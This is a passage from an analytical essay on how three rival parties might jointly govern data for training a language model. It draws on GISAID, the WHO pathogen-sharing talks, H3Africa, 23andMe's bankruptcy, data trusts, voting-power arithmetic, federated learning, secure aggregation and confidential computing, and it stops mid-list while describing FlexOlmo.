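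Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory, an idea it took from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty about plants, animals and other living resources. Fidler considers this a poor fit, because the treaty helps countries conserve things they value and Indonesia wanted to eradicate the virus. But he finds that no treaty in force when the dispute began obliged Indonesia to share. Its refusal gave Indonesia leverage. In May 2007 WHO's member states called for fair sharing of benefits as well as prompt sharing of viruses, and in 2011 they agreed a framework that linked influenza samples to vaccine supplies.

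Meanwhile a private initiative, GISAID, built a database for the genetic sequences of influenza viruses. It spent 18 months drafting an access agreement, and its *Database Access Agreement* page lists an official from Indonesia's health ministry among the agreement's contributors. So Indonesia, a reluctant supplier of data, helped shape the terms before the database opened in 2008.

Under the version of the agreement that GISAID (2011) put into effect, suppliers keep any ownership rights they have. Users must give their names, credit the laboratories behind each sequence and make their best efforts to involve the laboratory that obtained the sample. They may use the data commercially, including to develop vaccines, but may not pass it to anyone who has not accepted the agreement. Disputes involving a supplier follow the law of the supplier's own country.

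Indonesia thus gained recognition and a better chance of collaboration, but the agreement did not guarantee it any vaccine. Suppliers also gave up the right to revoke other users' licences while those users obey the terms, a right C might want to keep. Under a similar agreement, C could not withdraw its interviews from A's researchers simply because relations had worsened.

The bargain attracted states that had been reluctant to share data. UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* reports that Indonesia and other wary countries were willing to share through GISAID. In March 2013, China published H7N9 avian influenza sequences on GISAID the same day it told WHO about three human infections. GISAID later expanded to other viruses and now reports data on more than 17 million coronavirus samples.

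Trust in the custodian has fared less well. Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy* recounts that soon after the launch, GISAID and the Swiss institute that built the database both claimed to own it. In Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021), a dozen scientists described opaque access decisions, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. In 2023 GISAID barred a group of scientists who had used Chinese data to study the origin of COVID-19, but soon readmitted them, according to The Hindu.

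The latest dispute is about data feeds, the regularly updated bulk files that GISAID gave to selected projects. On 1 October 2025, GISAID stopped the coronavirus feed to Nextstrain, whose website shows how virus samples are related. Bedford and Neher (2025) say in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that GISAID told them its resources were limited and too few people were downloading the regional data packages they prepared. They reply that the packages were a by-product and that the feed was meant to keep the website up to date.

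GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints* (2026) gives its account of four terminated data feeds. The most serious charge is that one dashboard let people download the underlying data anonymously, despite assurances that it would not. If that is true, GISAID was defending the term that had persuaded suppliers to join. Its case against Nextstrain is much weaker, since it rests on the low number of downloads and alleges no breach. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's analyses itself and hand over the results. Nextstrain objected that its methods change continually and that it wanted to keep its own work clearly separate from other people's. GISAID says the developer welcomed the offer but did not follow it up. The feed was still off in February 2026, and Bedford and Neher did not expect it to return (*Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, 2026).

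Outsiders can't easily judge who is right in each case. But GISAID wrote the rules, audited the users and cut off the feeds, and when one developer appealed, GISAID's own Compliance Board heard the case. GISAID's agreement lets it suspend access without notice and change the terms, and continued use counts as acceptance. As custodian, GISAID has nearly all the power, and in Ostrom's terms the monitors don't clearly answer to the users.

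### The WHO talks: who controls the next virus?

States are now negotiating a similar bargain for other dangerous viruses. WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but its annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits is unfinished, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year to complete it. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of samples and raw data and to provide access through a network of national and regional institutions, with no need for a central store. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with several kinds of access.

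Both proposals include binding contracts, but the parties disagree about when the obligations should begin and how much the annex should specify in advance. By December 2025, more than 80 states had proposed draft contracts that would attach enforceable duties to access from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that this would slow early research and drive users to get their data elsewhere. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional bloc that spoke when talks resumed in September 2026 raised the subject of contracts.

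Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that control of data gives much leverage, because a company may be able to get the same pathogen from another country and it can be technically impractical to trace which sequence went into a product. Love would have governments impose the obligations when they authorise or buy the vaccine. For A, B and C, the objection is stronger for some data than for others, since a developer can find other newspapers in C's language but no substitute for C's interviews. Love's remedy might also suit them, since each government could refuse to buy a model whose developer had ignored the pool's terms.

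The September round ended without consensus, though Ramakrishnan found delegates calm and in no hurry (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). On 13 November 2026, the member states repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Almost twenty years after Indonesia stopped sending samples, states still disagree about what suppliers should receive in return.

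### H3Africa: a head start for local scientists

H3Africa (Human Heredity and Health in Africa) arose from distrust between unequal partners. Foreign scientists had often collected samples in Africa, analysed them abroad and published the results with little African involvement. The programme, which NIH and the British charity Wellcome funded from 2012 to 2022, put African institutions in charge of the research. It pooled genomic data, health records and biological samples. Repositories in Africa held the samples, and a European archive made the data available to approved researchers.

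H3Africa mostly delayed outside use instead of forbidding it. The teams that collected the data had several months to work on it alone. Outsiders could then apply for access, but a publication embargo of about a year let the original teams publish first. An access committee reviewed requests for data and samples, checking that each proposed use fitted the participants' consent.

In 2020 H3Africa researchers reported on the genomes of 426 people from 50 ethnolinguistic groups and found more than three million previously undescribed genetic variants. The embargo still allowed useful science, and it gave researchers with fewer computers and staff a fairer chance to do some of it. An embargo would do little for C, because C wants to keep A from reading the interviews at all, and a year's delay would not make them safe.

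An access committee like H3Africa's can refuse an outsider's application, but it has much less control over a partner that already has the samples, as a dispute in 2019 also showed. Whistleblowers accused the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genetics centre in Britain, of using African samples to develop a commercial DNA-testing chip without proper consent or legal agreements. The samples had reached Sanger through research partnerships, not through the committee. Stellenbosch University in South Africa asked for its samples back. The institute denied misusing them and said that an independent investigation had found no wrongdoing.

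### What made the sharing possible?

The four cases combine the same ingredients in different ways.

| Pool | Permitted purpose | Outside party | Shared need | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | Identifying the dead | ICMP held the data | Families needed remains from land that others controlled | Mostly foreign governments |
| Cyprus | Identifying the dead, without findings on blame or cause | One of three committee members | The same | Mostly foreign donors |
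| GISAID | Research and product development | A private body held the data | Early warning of epidemics | Public and private donors |
| H3Africa | Mainly health and genetic research | Funders and an access committee | African teams needed funds; the field needed African genomes | NIH and Wellcome |

Cyprus is the most informative case because the factors that may explain its success appeared at different times. The committee had a narrow mandate and an outside member from 1981, and families on both sides had needed answers since before then, but it identified no one for two decades. The work began after the leaders had reached further agreements, DNA testing had become practical and donors had started to pay. A narrow purpose and a neutral member were therefore not enough. Money was probably necessary, since the committee had said earlier that it needed major contributions to launch the project.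 But the money came at about the same time as the political will and the technology, so this case alone can't show how much each mattered.

A narrow purpose seems to have made cooperation tolerable in both missing persons programmes. It worked partly because identifying a Serb family's missing relative takes nothing away from a Bosniak family, and neither family has to accept the other's history of the war. GISAID managed without such a narrow purpose, but its suppliers were not asking one another to agree about a war.

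Outside custodians have a mixed record with pooled data. ICMP could hold data that no community would have entrusted to another, and it defended the families' consent against a powerful defendant. GISAID also persuaded wary states to share data, but it then became the main target of complaints. Contributors who use an outside custodian may not need to trust each other, but they do need to trust the custodian and have a way to correct or replace it.

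Of the four ingredients, A, B and C should examine shared need most closely. A Bosniak family whose son lay in Serb-held land could not find him with Bosniak data alone, and Serb families with sons in Bosniak-held land had the same problem. Indonesia, by contrast, withdrew when it thought the benefits were going only one way. A, B and C also need their pool unequally, since A could probably manage alone. Outside money might cover A's costs, but it would not make A need C's documents.

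Their pool would also lack a natural limit on its purpose. ICMP's database can show that a bone belongs to a missing brother, whereas a general-purpose model can produce an answer to almost any question, including who owns the disputed territory. A and C could come closer to the narrow Cypriot mandate by starting with a model that only transcribes speech. Even then, C would be wise to leave its interviews out, because giving A the recordings would endanger the families regardless of the model's purpose.

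## Who should hold the data, and who should vote?

The records of ICMP and GISAID suggest that contributors can't use a custodian's initial neutrality to predict how it will behave later. Its legal form is a better guide because it determines whom the custodian must serve, who can sue it, and what happens to the data if it runs out of money.

### Six kinds of custodian

The table gives the usual position in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States. Details vary, and a contract can add duties that the legal form does not impose.

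| Form | Whom it must serve | Who can usually sue | If the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The beneficiaries, with undivided loyalty | Any beneficiary | Trustees' personal creditors normally cannot take trust property |
| Cooperative | The cooperative, which members control, usually with one vote each | The cooperative; members in limited cases | Its property goes to pay creditors |
| Consortium under contract | The other parties, as far as the contract says | Any party to the contract | There may be no separate body to fail, but the member that runs the servers can |
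| Charity | Its charitable purpose | A regulator or attorney general; contributors rarely | Creditors come first, and any surplus goes to a similar purpose |
| Company | The company, which in practice mostly means its shareholders | The company; contributors only under a contract or data protection law | Its property goes to pay creditors |
| Public body | The purposes in the law that created it | People its decisions affect, through judicial review | It rarely goes bankrupt, but a government can abolish or redirect it |

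If a charity held the data for A, B and C, and its board approved A's researchers but stalled C's, C would usually have to persuade a regulator in the country where the charity was registered to step in. A public body would normally belong to one of the three governments. The governments could create a joint body by treaty, but treaties often make such bodies immune from national courts, so the treaty would have to give the contributors another way to bring a claim.

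Fia and van Maanen (2025), in *Through thick and thin*, object to lists of governance models because such lists read like a menu and leave out the political choice between the models. The choice is political here because a company with shares in proportion to data would favour A, while a cooperative with one vote per member would favour B and C.

### What bankruptcy did to 23andMe's data

23andMe, an American company, analysed customers' saliva to tell them about their ancestry and health risks. More than 80 per cent of customers also let researchers use their data. In 2023 hackers obtained data on about 7 million customers, and the resulting legal claims contributed to the company's bankruptcy in March 2025.

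That June, Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale of 23andMe's business (*In re 23andMe Holding Co.*). Bidding had opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million but lost to a $305 million offer from TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up and funded.

More than 30 states objected at first, and five persisted. Their genetic privacy laws required a testing company to get each customer's separate consent before transferring genetic data to someone else. The deal avoided this requirement by having 23andMe move the data into a new, wholly owned subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that neither step needed consent, the first because it kept the data within the corporate family. 23andMe had also warned customers in its privacy statement since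 2007 that it might sell their information along with the business, although elsewhere on its website it assured them that they were in control.

Even if a custodian promises C never to transfer the interviews, they could still pass to a new owner, because a buyer can acquire the custodian itself. C's agreement should therefore treat a change in control of the custodian as a transfer.

The wording of C's clause also matters. A clause returning the interviews if the custodian became insolvent might well fail, since US bankruptcy law lets a debtor sell property despite terms that would take it away because of the bankruptcy. A restriction that applies at all times has a better chance. Walsh relied on an earlier case in which a bankruptcy trustee could not sell a farm cooperative's certificates without the board consent its bylaws required. But it is uncertain whether even this kind of restriction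 would hold, because another appeals court allowed a similar transfer under a reorganisation plan. A non-profit custodian gives slightly more protection, because the bankruptcy statute expressly requires it to obey ordinary law when it sells property. For a company, Walsh had to infer the same duty from past cases.

Neil Richards, a privacy expert brought in through the court process, recommended that customers should have to opt in before TTAM could use their data. Walsh refused. He thought little would change for customers, who would deal with the same staff under the same privacy policy. He also thought an opt-in rule might sink the sale, or lead the company to use a reorganisation plan that needed no consent and cost perhaps $20 million more. Under such a plan, customers would not get some extra protections TTAM had promised, including limits on future sales.

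Customers could still delete their accounts, and about 1.9 million of them, roughly one in eight, did so between the bankruptcy filing and the hearing. Walsh accepted that others could not, because they had lost their passwords or died. The customers harmed by the breach were also the company's main creditors, so selling their data would help pay their compensation.

California's later efforts show how little an objector can do after a sale. A district judge doubted that the state was entitled to challenge the sale (Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*), and the state dropped its appeal in August 2025. Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026) reports that Walsh then barred the state from claiming money from the former 23andMe over the breach, and puts the total payout to customers at $46.75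 million. In October 2026 the company nevertheless agreed to pay California $6 million, if the court approves (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026). The new owner has appointed a privacy board to give it "strategic guidance" (23andMe Research Institute, 2025), but C would want a board that could stop a sale.

### Would a data trust do better?

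Richards also wanted TTAM to promise not to use data against its customers' best interests. Walsh liked the idea but said he could not make it work. He asked who would decide what the duty required, who could enforce it and which tribunal would settle disputes. A trust's terms can specify all of this before anything goes wrong.

Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, propose that people pool their legal rights over their personal data and appoint independent trustees to exercise them. The trustees bargain with companies and researchers for the members, within terms the members have set. They may take a fee, but they may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust.

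Other scholars had suggested imposing such duties on the companies that collect data. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company cannot be loyal to its users while it makes money from their data for shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who prescribes drugs from a firm she owns shares in. The same reasoning would disqualify a custodian that belonged to A's government, however good its staff.

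The model has several weaknesses, some of which Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge. Trustees can only exercise rights that already exist. European data protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in some circumstances, but it gives nobody similar rights over a newspaper archive. A trust could therefore protect C's interviews much better than most of the pool. Trust law also varies between countries, and some legal systems have nothing quite like it. A and C would have to accept the same court, and its orders would have to be enforceable wherever the servers were.

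Divided loyalties are a harder problem. If A and C are beneficiaries of the same trust, its trustees owe loyalty to both, and almost any decision about the interviews will harm one of them. Delacroix and Lawrence expect many trusts with different aims, and people can choose between them and switch. That suggests a separate trust for each contributor, with trustees who owe no loyalty to the others, and a joint body for what they do together, which would still need a way to vote.

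### Counting votes

Suppose A, B and C receive votes in proportion to their documents, so A has 50, B has 30 and C has 20. C has a fifth of the votes, but its share of the power depends on how many votes a motion needs.

A standard way to measure this is the Banzhaf index, which is based on every combination of voters that can pass a motion. A voter is critical to a combination if the motion would fail without that voter. Each voter's index is the number of combinations to which that voter is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters.

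If a motion needs 51 votes, A and B can pass it together with 80, A and C with 70, and all three with 100, but B and C have only 50 between them. A is critical to all three winning combinations. B and C are each critical only as A's sole partner, because A needs just one of them to win. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so A has three-fifths of the power, and B and C have one-fifth each, even though B has ten more votes than C. Raising the threshold to 67 makes no difference, because the smallest winning combination, A and C, has 70 votes.

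With the threshold at 75, A and C can no longer pass a motion together. The only winning combinations are A with B, and all three together. A and B are critical to both, so C's vote never changes the result.

| Votes needed | Winning combinations | Times critical: A, B, C | Share of power: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 70 | AB, AC, ABC | 3, 1, 1 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 71 to 80 | AB, ABC | 2, 2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
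| 81 to 100 | ABC | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

C might well ask for the higher threshold, since groups often require large majorities to protect minorities. Here it would leave C with a fifth of the votes but no influence. The states that founded the European Economic Community made this mistake in their 1957 treaty, which gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never decide the result.

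The index also treats every combination as equally likely, although A and C will hardly ever agree about their dispute. In votes on that dispute, with a threshold of 51, A can win if it persuades B, but C can at best keep things as they are, even if it persuades B.

Allocating votes in proportion to documents also rewards quantity. If A added three more documents for every hundred already in the pool, its share would rise to 51.5 per cent and it could pass motions alone. The contributors would be wise to fix the votes in their founding agreement, so that later contributions don't change them.

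### Equal votes, vetoes and tie-breakers

If each of the three contributors has one vote, any two can pass a motion, and each has a third of the power. Deadlock is unlikely as long as everyone votes. But when A and C oppose each other, B must either take sides, which it hoped to avoid when it joined the project, or abstain and leave the vote tied.

If every contributor has a veto, C could deny A access to C's interviews, but A could also stop the project from hiring an auditor or paying its staff, much as the Cyprus committee's consensus rule let either community block a decision. A veto also favours whoever is content with the present arrangement. If A's researchers already have access to the interviews, A can veto a motion to remove it. The agreement therefore needs a default for when the contributors cannot agree, and for the interviews, the default should be that nobody has access.

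Limiting vetoes to listed matters leaves fewer chances for deadlock. A sensible list might cover new uses of a contributor's own data, the release of model weights, the admission of members, a change of custodian and amendments to the agreement. Two votes out of three would settle everything else. The contributors may still argue about what the list covers, especially if its wording is vague. Bosnia's constitution lets parliamentary delegates of each of its three main peoples object that a measure harms their "vital interest", a term it does not define. Objections that a joint commission cannot resolve go to the Constitutional Court.

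An independent chair could break ties and rule on whether a matter is listed. This would let the project keep going while A and C quarrelled, but the chair might end up deciding everything important. If A and C both have to approve the chair, they may deadlock over the appointment instead. Letting an outside institution appoint the chair for a fixed term would be safer, with the previous chair staying in office until the successor arrives. The chair should not be able to override a contributor's veto over its own data, because C would then have to trust one person with its interviews.

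Equal votes for routine matters, a short list of vetoes and an outside chair look like the best combination for these three contributors. A would get less of a say than it wanted, but B and C could offer it something in return, such as more time on the shared computers. The arrangement suits decisions about archives better than decisions about the model's behaviour, because it is clear who contributed each archive but not whose data produced an answer about the border.

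### How AI projects have shared control

BigScience, an international research collaboration coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, trained the open language model BLOOM in 2022. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite et al., 2022) describes the collaboration's design for sharing control of data. Data hosts in different places would store the data and give developers access on terms agreed with the people who provided it. A stewardship organisation would coordinate the hosts and represent the groups with a stake in the data. No single government or company would need to hold the whole pool.

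BigScience put only part of this into practice. BLOOM's training began on a French public supercomputer in March 2022, about three months before the paper appeared at a conference. The training text came to about 1.6 terabytes in 46 human and 13 programming languages. Participants had chosen and documented the sources for about 62 per cent of it. The other 38 per cent came from an existing web crawl, and the people who wrote that text had no seat on any governing body. The project chose sources carefully, but the stewardship organisation remained mostly a plan while the model was being built. A, B and C would need their joint body to be working before they transferred any data.

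A single institution, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), runs Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America, with support from Chile's science ministry, according to Marca Chile (2026). The data include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and Colombian schoolbooks, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* counts 33 institutional alliances across 15 countries and says the model builds on Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta. By October 2026, close to 60 institutions were participating, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026), though the two sources may count differently.

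These alliances have brought in a great deal of text on a small budget. Euronews (2026) puts the funding at $550,000, mainly from a regional development bank. But a long list of partners doesn't show that each partner can refuse a use of its data. CENIA also relies on foreign companies for computing. It developed the first version on Amazon's cloud and now runs the model on Microsoft's. Microsoft has promised $250,000 in cloud credits, and TeleSemana notes that their memorandum leaves open the terms on which others may use, change or redistribute the model. Latin American libraries and universities may be comfortable with a Chilean lead because they share an interest in better models for the region, but C would not accept A's national AI centre in the same role.

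Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has kept much tighter control. It is a charity that belongs to five iwi, or tribes. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days, and it used the recordings to build speech recognition. Te Hiku regards itself as the caretaker of the recordings rather than their owner, and it releases data and software under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. Would-be users have to ask, and Te Hiku judges requests by Māori custom and by whether the benefits will return to the people the data came from.

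The licence gives a community a practical way to refuse access to its data, even to companies that would pay, but it binds only those who accept it. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the internet without needing Te Hiku's archive. C's interviews would be better protected than recordings of a widely spoken language, provided C had never put them online.

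Te Hiku's approach fits the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They were partly a response to open-data principles that encouraged sharing without addressing who held power over the data. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that the CARE principles assert a group's control over data as well as the individual's. That would help C object to a use that identified no one but mapped where its people lived. The principles help much less when two peoples claim authority over the same records, such as the land registers of the disputed territory.

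### Who speaks for a divided community?

A veto for C helps C's people only if they accept the person who casts it. If C's culture ministry holds the seat, it might trade access to the interviews for more training in C's language, which the families in the interviews would never have agreed to. An exile group might claim to speak for the same families. Serb families in Bosnia complained even about the Serbs on the missing persons board, so giving the seat to someone from the families' own group may not be enough.

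Fia and van Maanen find that writers on data commons use "community" to mean people harmed by data, volunteers who pool their data, or the residents of a city, usually without examining the term. An agreement that gives "the community" a veto is equally unclear unless it specifies which body exercises the veto and how members can replace that body.

Fixed seats can exclude smaller groups. Bosnia's constitution reserves its presidency and the upper house of its parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Two citizens, one Roma and one Jewish, challenged their exclusion, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour in *Sejdić and Finci* (2009). A pool that seats only A, B and C could similarly exclude a minority that lives in the disputed territory and identifies with none of them.

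One remedy is to give the people in an especially sensitive collection the veto over it. Delacroix and Lawrence would require trustees to check that data are the contributor's to give. Under that rule, storing the recordings would not entitle C's archive to offer the interviews. The families could elect their own trustees, whose refusal C's ministry could not override. This adds another veto, but it covers only one collection, and the pool could continue without that collection. Families may still disagree with one another, because an interview with one family can name its neighbours. Delacroix and Lawrence list data that come from several people as one of the practical difficulties for trusts.

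The joint body also needs a rule for when rival groups claim C's seat. It cannot stop all its work until they settle the dispute, and if it chose between them, A would have a vote on who represented C. It could instead make routine decisions with C's seat empty and refuse any new use of C's data until the dispute ended, so that a split among C's people would not give A access to C's archive.

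## Can a model be trained without handing the data over?

C's veto over its interviews protects the families only while nobody else has a copy. Four arrangements let a group train a model without contributors receiving each other's records, though all four still require the contributors to trust someone.

| Arrangement | Where the data sit | Whom it protects contributors from | Whom they must still trust |
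|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research environment | With the custodian | Data users, including other contributors | The custodian and the staff who check outputs |
| Federated learning | With each contributor | Anyone who wants the raw records | Whoever writes the training program, and whoever sees the updates or the model |
| Confidential computing | On a shared machine, encrypted | The custodian and the machine's owner | The chip maker and whoever writes the program |
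| Separately trained parts | With each contributor | Anyone who wants the raw records | Whoever writes the training program, and whoever receives a finished part |

### Keeping the data in one guarded place

In a secure research environment, the pool stays on the custodian's servers and approved users log in to work on it there. Before a user can take a result away, a member of staff checks it, which is called an output check. If A's researcher asks to export a table that shows a single interviewee from a named hamlet, the checker should refuse.

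A secure research environment protects contributors from data users, but the custodian can see everything. It also does little to stop users from taking away what they read on the screen, since A's historian could memorise a name or photograph the monitor. In a stricter version, users submit a program and never see the records. These environments can also fail, as UK Biobank runs one and its data turned up for sale.

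Output checks were designed for tables and charts, and a trained model is much harder to check. Staff can read a table of twenty rows, but nobody can tell from reading seven billion weights whether the model contains an interview. The custodian can give the model the opening of a document and see whether it continues word for word, but a model that doesn't may still reveal names or places in different wording. It is safer to keep the model inside the environment too and let people send it questions, which gives the custodian control of the model as well as the data.

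### Sending the training to the data

In federated learning, each contributor keeps its data on its own computers. A coordinator sends everyone the same model, and each contributor trains it on local data and sends back the changed weights. The coordinator averages them and sends out the new model to start another round.

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced the standard version, federated averaging. Each contributor k repeats this step on its own data:

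w_k ← w_k − η∇F_k(w_k)

Here w_k is the contributor's copy of the weights, F_k is the model's error on its data, ∇F_k is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The coordinator then computes the average:

w = (n_A·w_A + n_B·w_B + n_C·w_C) / (n_A + n_B + n_C)

where n is the number of training examples each contributor has. Suppose the shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and one particular weight comes back as 0.10 from A, 0.20 from B and 0.60 from C. The new value is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.23. If the three counted equally, it would be 0.30. So the formula gives A half the influence over every weight, whatever the founding agreement says about votes, and the contributors should decide on it as deliberately as they decide on the votes.

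The raw records stay with each contributor, but the updates carry information about them. In many language models, the first layer has a separate list of numbers for each word or part of a word, and a training step mainly changes the lists for the words it has just processed. If C trained on a single interview, its update could show which rare village names the interview contained. An attacker can also try to reconstruct the interview by inventing a text, calculating the update it would produce, and adjusting the text until that update matches C's. Larger batches of documents and more training between rounds make this harder.

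Differential privacy limits such leaks. Each contributor caps the effect of any one record on its update and adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown ways to reduce this loss only in controlled settings, not on the largest deployed systems. The protection usually covers a single record, so it could hide one family's interview while revealing the region where most of the families lived.

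### Adding up updates without reading them

The coordinator needs only the total of the updates, so contributors can hide the individual ones. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a method that researchers at Google proposed. Each pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel in the total.

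Suppose each update is a single number. A's is 5, B's is 8 and C's is 2. A and B share the mask 11, A and C share 4, and B and C share 7.

| Contributor | Private value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 11 + 4 | 20 |
| B | 8 | − 11 + 7 | 4 |
| C | 2 | − 4 − 7 | −9 |

The coordinator adds 20, 4 and −9 and gets 15, the true sum of 5, 8 and 2, because each mask was added once and subtracted once. In a real system, the masks are random numbers from a very large range, with a new one for every weight, so the coordinator can't learn anything from a masked value on its own.

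If C's connection fails after A and B have sent their values, the masks they share with C no longer cancel. Every contributor therefore gives the others pieces of its secrets in advance, which the coordinator can use to rebuild the missing masks. But if C is only late, the coordinator could then unmask C's value when it arrives. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each contributor also adds a private mask to prevent this.

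Secure aggregation protects contributors from the coordinator, but in a pool of three, two contributors can work together to uncover the third's value. If A and B tell each other their values, 5 and 8, they can subtract both from the total of 15 and learn that C's value is 2. Better encryption would not help, because the answer follows from the total itself. A alone learns only that B and C have 10 between them. The three-user example in *LightSecAgg* is therefore designed to protect privacy against one prying user, not two.

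In a pool of a hundred, 99 members would have to conspire to expose the last one. C could ask for more members, but they would have to be independent of A. Three universities that answer to A's government, for example, would add no protection. C can also add noise before it applies the masks, so that A and B recover only a noisy value. But hiding updates also hides faulty or malicious ones, as *SAFELearning* (2021) points out.

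### Federated learning between real institutions

Federated training works technically, even for large models. Kotevska and colleagues describe a system that links three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos. They first tested it with models of up to 70 billion weights, on recent scientific papers divided equally among the laboratories. The laboratories have since used it to train models on proprietary data spread across their sites, exchanging only weights.

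In a separate project, four US Department of Energy supercomputers trained a model with seven billion weights to answer chemistry questions. Each had different kinds of questions, much as A, B and C have different kinds of text. The shared model's error fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and it consistently did better than any model trained at one site. However, the four sites had reserved their machines for the same period. In a smaller study without reservations, queueing for the machines could take up most of the total time.

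Training across borders has so far been more modest. In *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026), Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues connected a site in Britain to one in Thailand and trained a model on artificial chest X-rays. No patient's data were at risk, so this was mainly a test of the software and the approval process. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes how hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg trained a model to outline children's organs for radiotherapy. Firewalls blocked a direct connection, so the two sites exchanged weights through a cloud storage service. That was sensible between friendly hospitals, but it brought an outside organisation into the system.

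FLIP's approval rules are more relevant to A, B and C than its X-rays are. Each site decides whether to join each project, and the software sends no job to a site that has not agreed. At the time of the trial, administrators of the central hub could record that agreement. Since September 2026, only someone with permission at the site can record it. C should insist on the newer rule, because under the older one its consent could depend on whoever ran the hub.

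A hub also gives one institution a special position. Other systems let sites exchange updates directly and choose a new leader each round. Garcia-Dias and colleagues preferred a hub because it keeps all approvals in one place for audit and requires less of small sites, though they accept that a larger group of equals might choose differently.

Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review of 8,149 comparisons, in which central training beat federated learning 78 per cent of the time on measures such as accuracy, but only 51 per cent of the time on measures of how well a model ranks cases. Where both methods were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Federated and similar methods beat training at one site in 83 per cent of comparisons on accuracy. These are mostly medical prediction models, so the exact figures may not carry over to a language model,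 but keeping data apart seems to reduce performance much less than working alone does.

None of this shows that federated learning works between organisations that distrust each other. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had worked on such projects between organisations. All of them said their projects relied on established relationships and legal contracts, and every deployed system had one trusted coordinator. Some did not use extra privacy technology because they thought it was unnecessary with the partners they had. One interviewee from finance expected people to eventually refuse to trust a single party, but the systems in use still required that trust.

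### Computing on data that stay locked

Computers usually encrypt data on disks and when sending it across a network, but decrypt it in memory to work on it. Whoever runs the machine can then read it. Confidential computing prevents this with a chip that sets aside a protected area of memory. The data is readable only inside the chip, so the machine's owner sees only encrypted data.

A, B and C would first agree on a training program and inspect it. The custodian would load it into the protected area, and the chip would issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran. Each contributor would check the statement before sending the key to its data. The program would then decrypt the three archives, train the model on them together and release only the weights.

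This protects each contributor from the custodian, from the company that owns the computers and, if the program releases nothing else, from the other contributors. It also avoids the repeated exchange of updates. But it cannot make a bad program safe. If the agreed program writes C's interviews into its output, the hardware protects them only until that output is released.

The contributors must also trust the company that made the chip, because the attestation relies on its keys. Few companies make suitable chips, and the leading ones are American, so A and C would both depend on a foreign supplier and its government's export rules. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware, especially when they can physically handle the machine, so a server on A's territory would be a poor choice even with the best chips. Kotevska and colleagues treat confidential computing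 as one layer alongside encryption, secure aggregation and differential privacy, so that one failure does not expose everything.

### FlexOlmo: train the parts separately

Federated learning mixes everyone's contribution into the same weights. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released FlexOlmo, which keeps the contributions separate. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each word or part of a word. Developers usually train the experts together, but in FlexOlmo each data owner trains its own, in four steps.

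1. Ai2 trains a public model on open web text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner makes a small model with two experts, both copied from the public model. It freezes one of them, along with all the shared parts, and trains the other on its own data.
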